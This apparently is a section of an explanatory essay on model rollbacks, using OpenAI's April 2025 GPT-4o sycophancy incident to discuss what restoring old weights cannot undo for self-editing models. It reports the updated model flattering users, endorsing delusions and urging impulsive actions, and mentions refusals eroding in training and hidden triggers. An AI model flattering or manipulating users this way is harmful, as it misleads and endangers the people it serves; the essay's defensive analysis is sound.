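In April 2025, OpenAI restored an earlier model for hundreds of millions of users after releasing a faulty update. This is a rare public example of a rollback at that scale, though it didn't involve self-modification, because the company had trained the update itself.

OpenAI's *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o* reports that the GPT‑4o update was meant to make the model's default personality feel more intuitive and effective, but the model flattered users and agreed with them too readily. OpenAI's later *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) adds that the model validated doubts, fuelled anger and urged impulsive actions.

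OpenAI's release tests didn't stop the update. The company later said it had focused too much on short-term feedback, and The Decoder's *OpenAI rolls back ChatGPT model update after complaints about tone* (2025) reports that thumbs-up ratings had carried too much weight in training. People often like flattering answers, so a test based on similar ratings could have counted the fault as an improvement. According to Constellation Research's *OpenAI delivers postmortem on GPT-4o's sycophancy* (2025), the company concluded that it should test for behaviour problems as it would for any other safety risk.

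VentureBeat's *OpenAI rolls back ChatGPT's sycophancy and explains what went wrong* (2025) describes widespread user reports of excessive praise from ChatGPT, including support for delusions and destructive ideas.

OpenAI says it updated the model on 25 April and began rolling the update back on 28 April. On 29 April, its chief executive, Sam Altman, wrote that the rollback was complete for free users and that he hoped it would be finished for paying users later that day. Neowin's *OpenAI rolls back GPT-4o update after backlash, explains what went wrong* (2025), which quotes his post, puts ChatGPT's active users at 500 million.

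The fault was therefore live for about three days before the reversal began, and the reversal took roughly another day. Faster copying would have saved little of that time. Better tests before release, or recognizing the fault sooner, could have saved much more.

A similar delay would cause more trouble in a system that keeps editing itself. If it merged one edit a day, three more could be in place before anyone began to withdraw the first, and the operator would have to decide what to do with all of them.

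### Effects outside the restored model

OpenAI could restore the old GPT-4o, but it couldn't retract the answers people had already read or undo any decisions they had based on them. Georgetown Law's *Tech Brief* on the episode describes how the updated model endorsed harmful and delusional statements.

A model with access to email, files or payments may have sent messages, deleted records, created accounts or installed software, and restoring its earlier weights doesn't reverse these actions. Some of this can be repaired, but each system needs its own repair. Operators need a log that records each of the model's actions and the model version that took it, stored where the model can't edit it. They should also cancel any passwords or access keys that the faulty version could read, because copies may exist elsewhere.

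Restoring earlier weights doesn't remove copies that other people have downloaded. OpenAI could withdraw its GPT-4o update because the model ran on servers it controlled, while the Qwen models used in the self-editing experiments are available for download. If a developer published a self-edited version and later found a fault, people who had downloaded it could keep using it or build new models from it. The developer could publish a warning and the file's hash to help others recognise the faulty version, but couldn't make them delete it.

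Data from the faulty model can also bring the problem back. Users' ratings of flattering answers could train the next model to flatter, and the answers themselves might end up in a training set. If the data carries version labels, an operator could remove everything that a withdrawn version helped produce. Miles, for example, records which weights produced each turn of a conversation and can discard whole groups of training examples if any part comes from weights that are too old.

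Restoring the old weights doesn't change any new model that developers have already trained on the faulty model's output. Developers would have to test the new model for the same fault and perhaps train it again without the affected data. They should also repeat any evaluation the faulty model performed, such as scoring answers or choosing between edits.

Finally, a fault may be older than anyone thought. If refusals weaken gradually, as they did under Absolute Zero's training, the previous snapshot will be only slightly better than the current model. When operators discover a new kind of fault, they can write a test for it and run it on old snapshots. If the fault persists once it has appeared, they can find the first faulty snapshot by starting in the middle and halving the range each time, which takes about six tests for 40 snapshots.

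That search works only if operators kept a version from before the fault. Keeping just the last few versions is risky for a system that edits itself often, because a slow decline can start before the oldest of them was saved. Operators should also keep the original weights and some widely spaced versions in between. If a hidden trigger was already in the original weights, no snapshot is clean, and operators have to train the fault out or switch to a different model.
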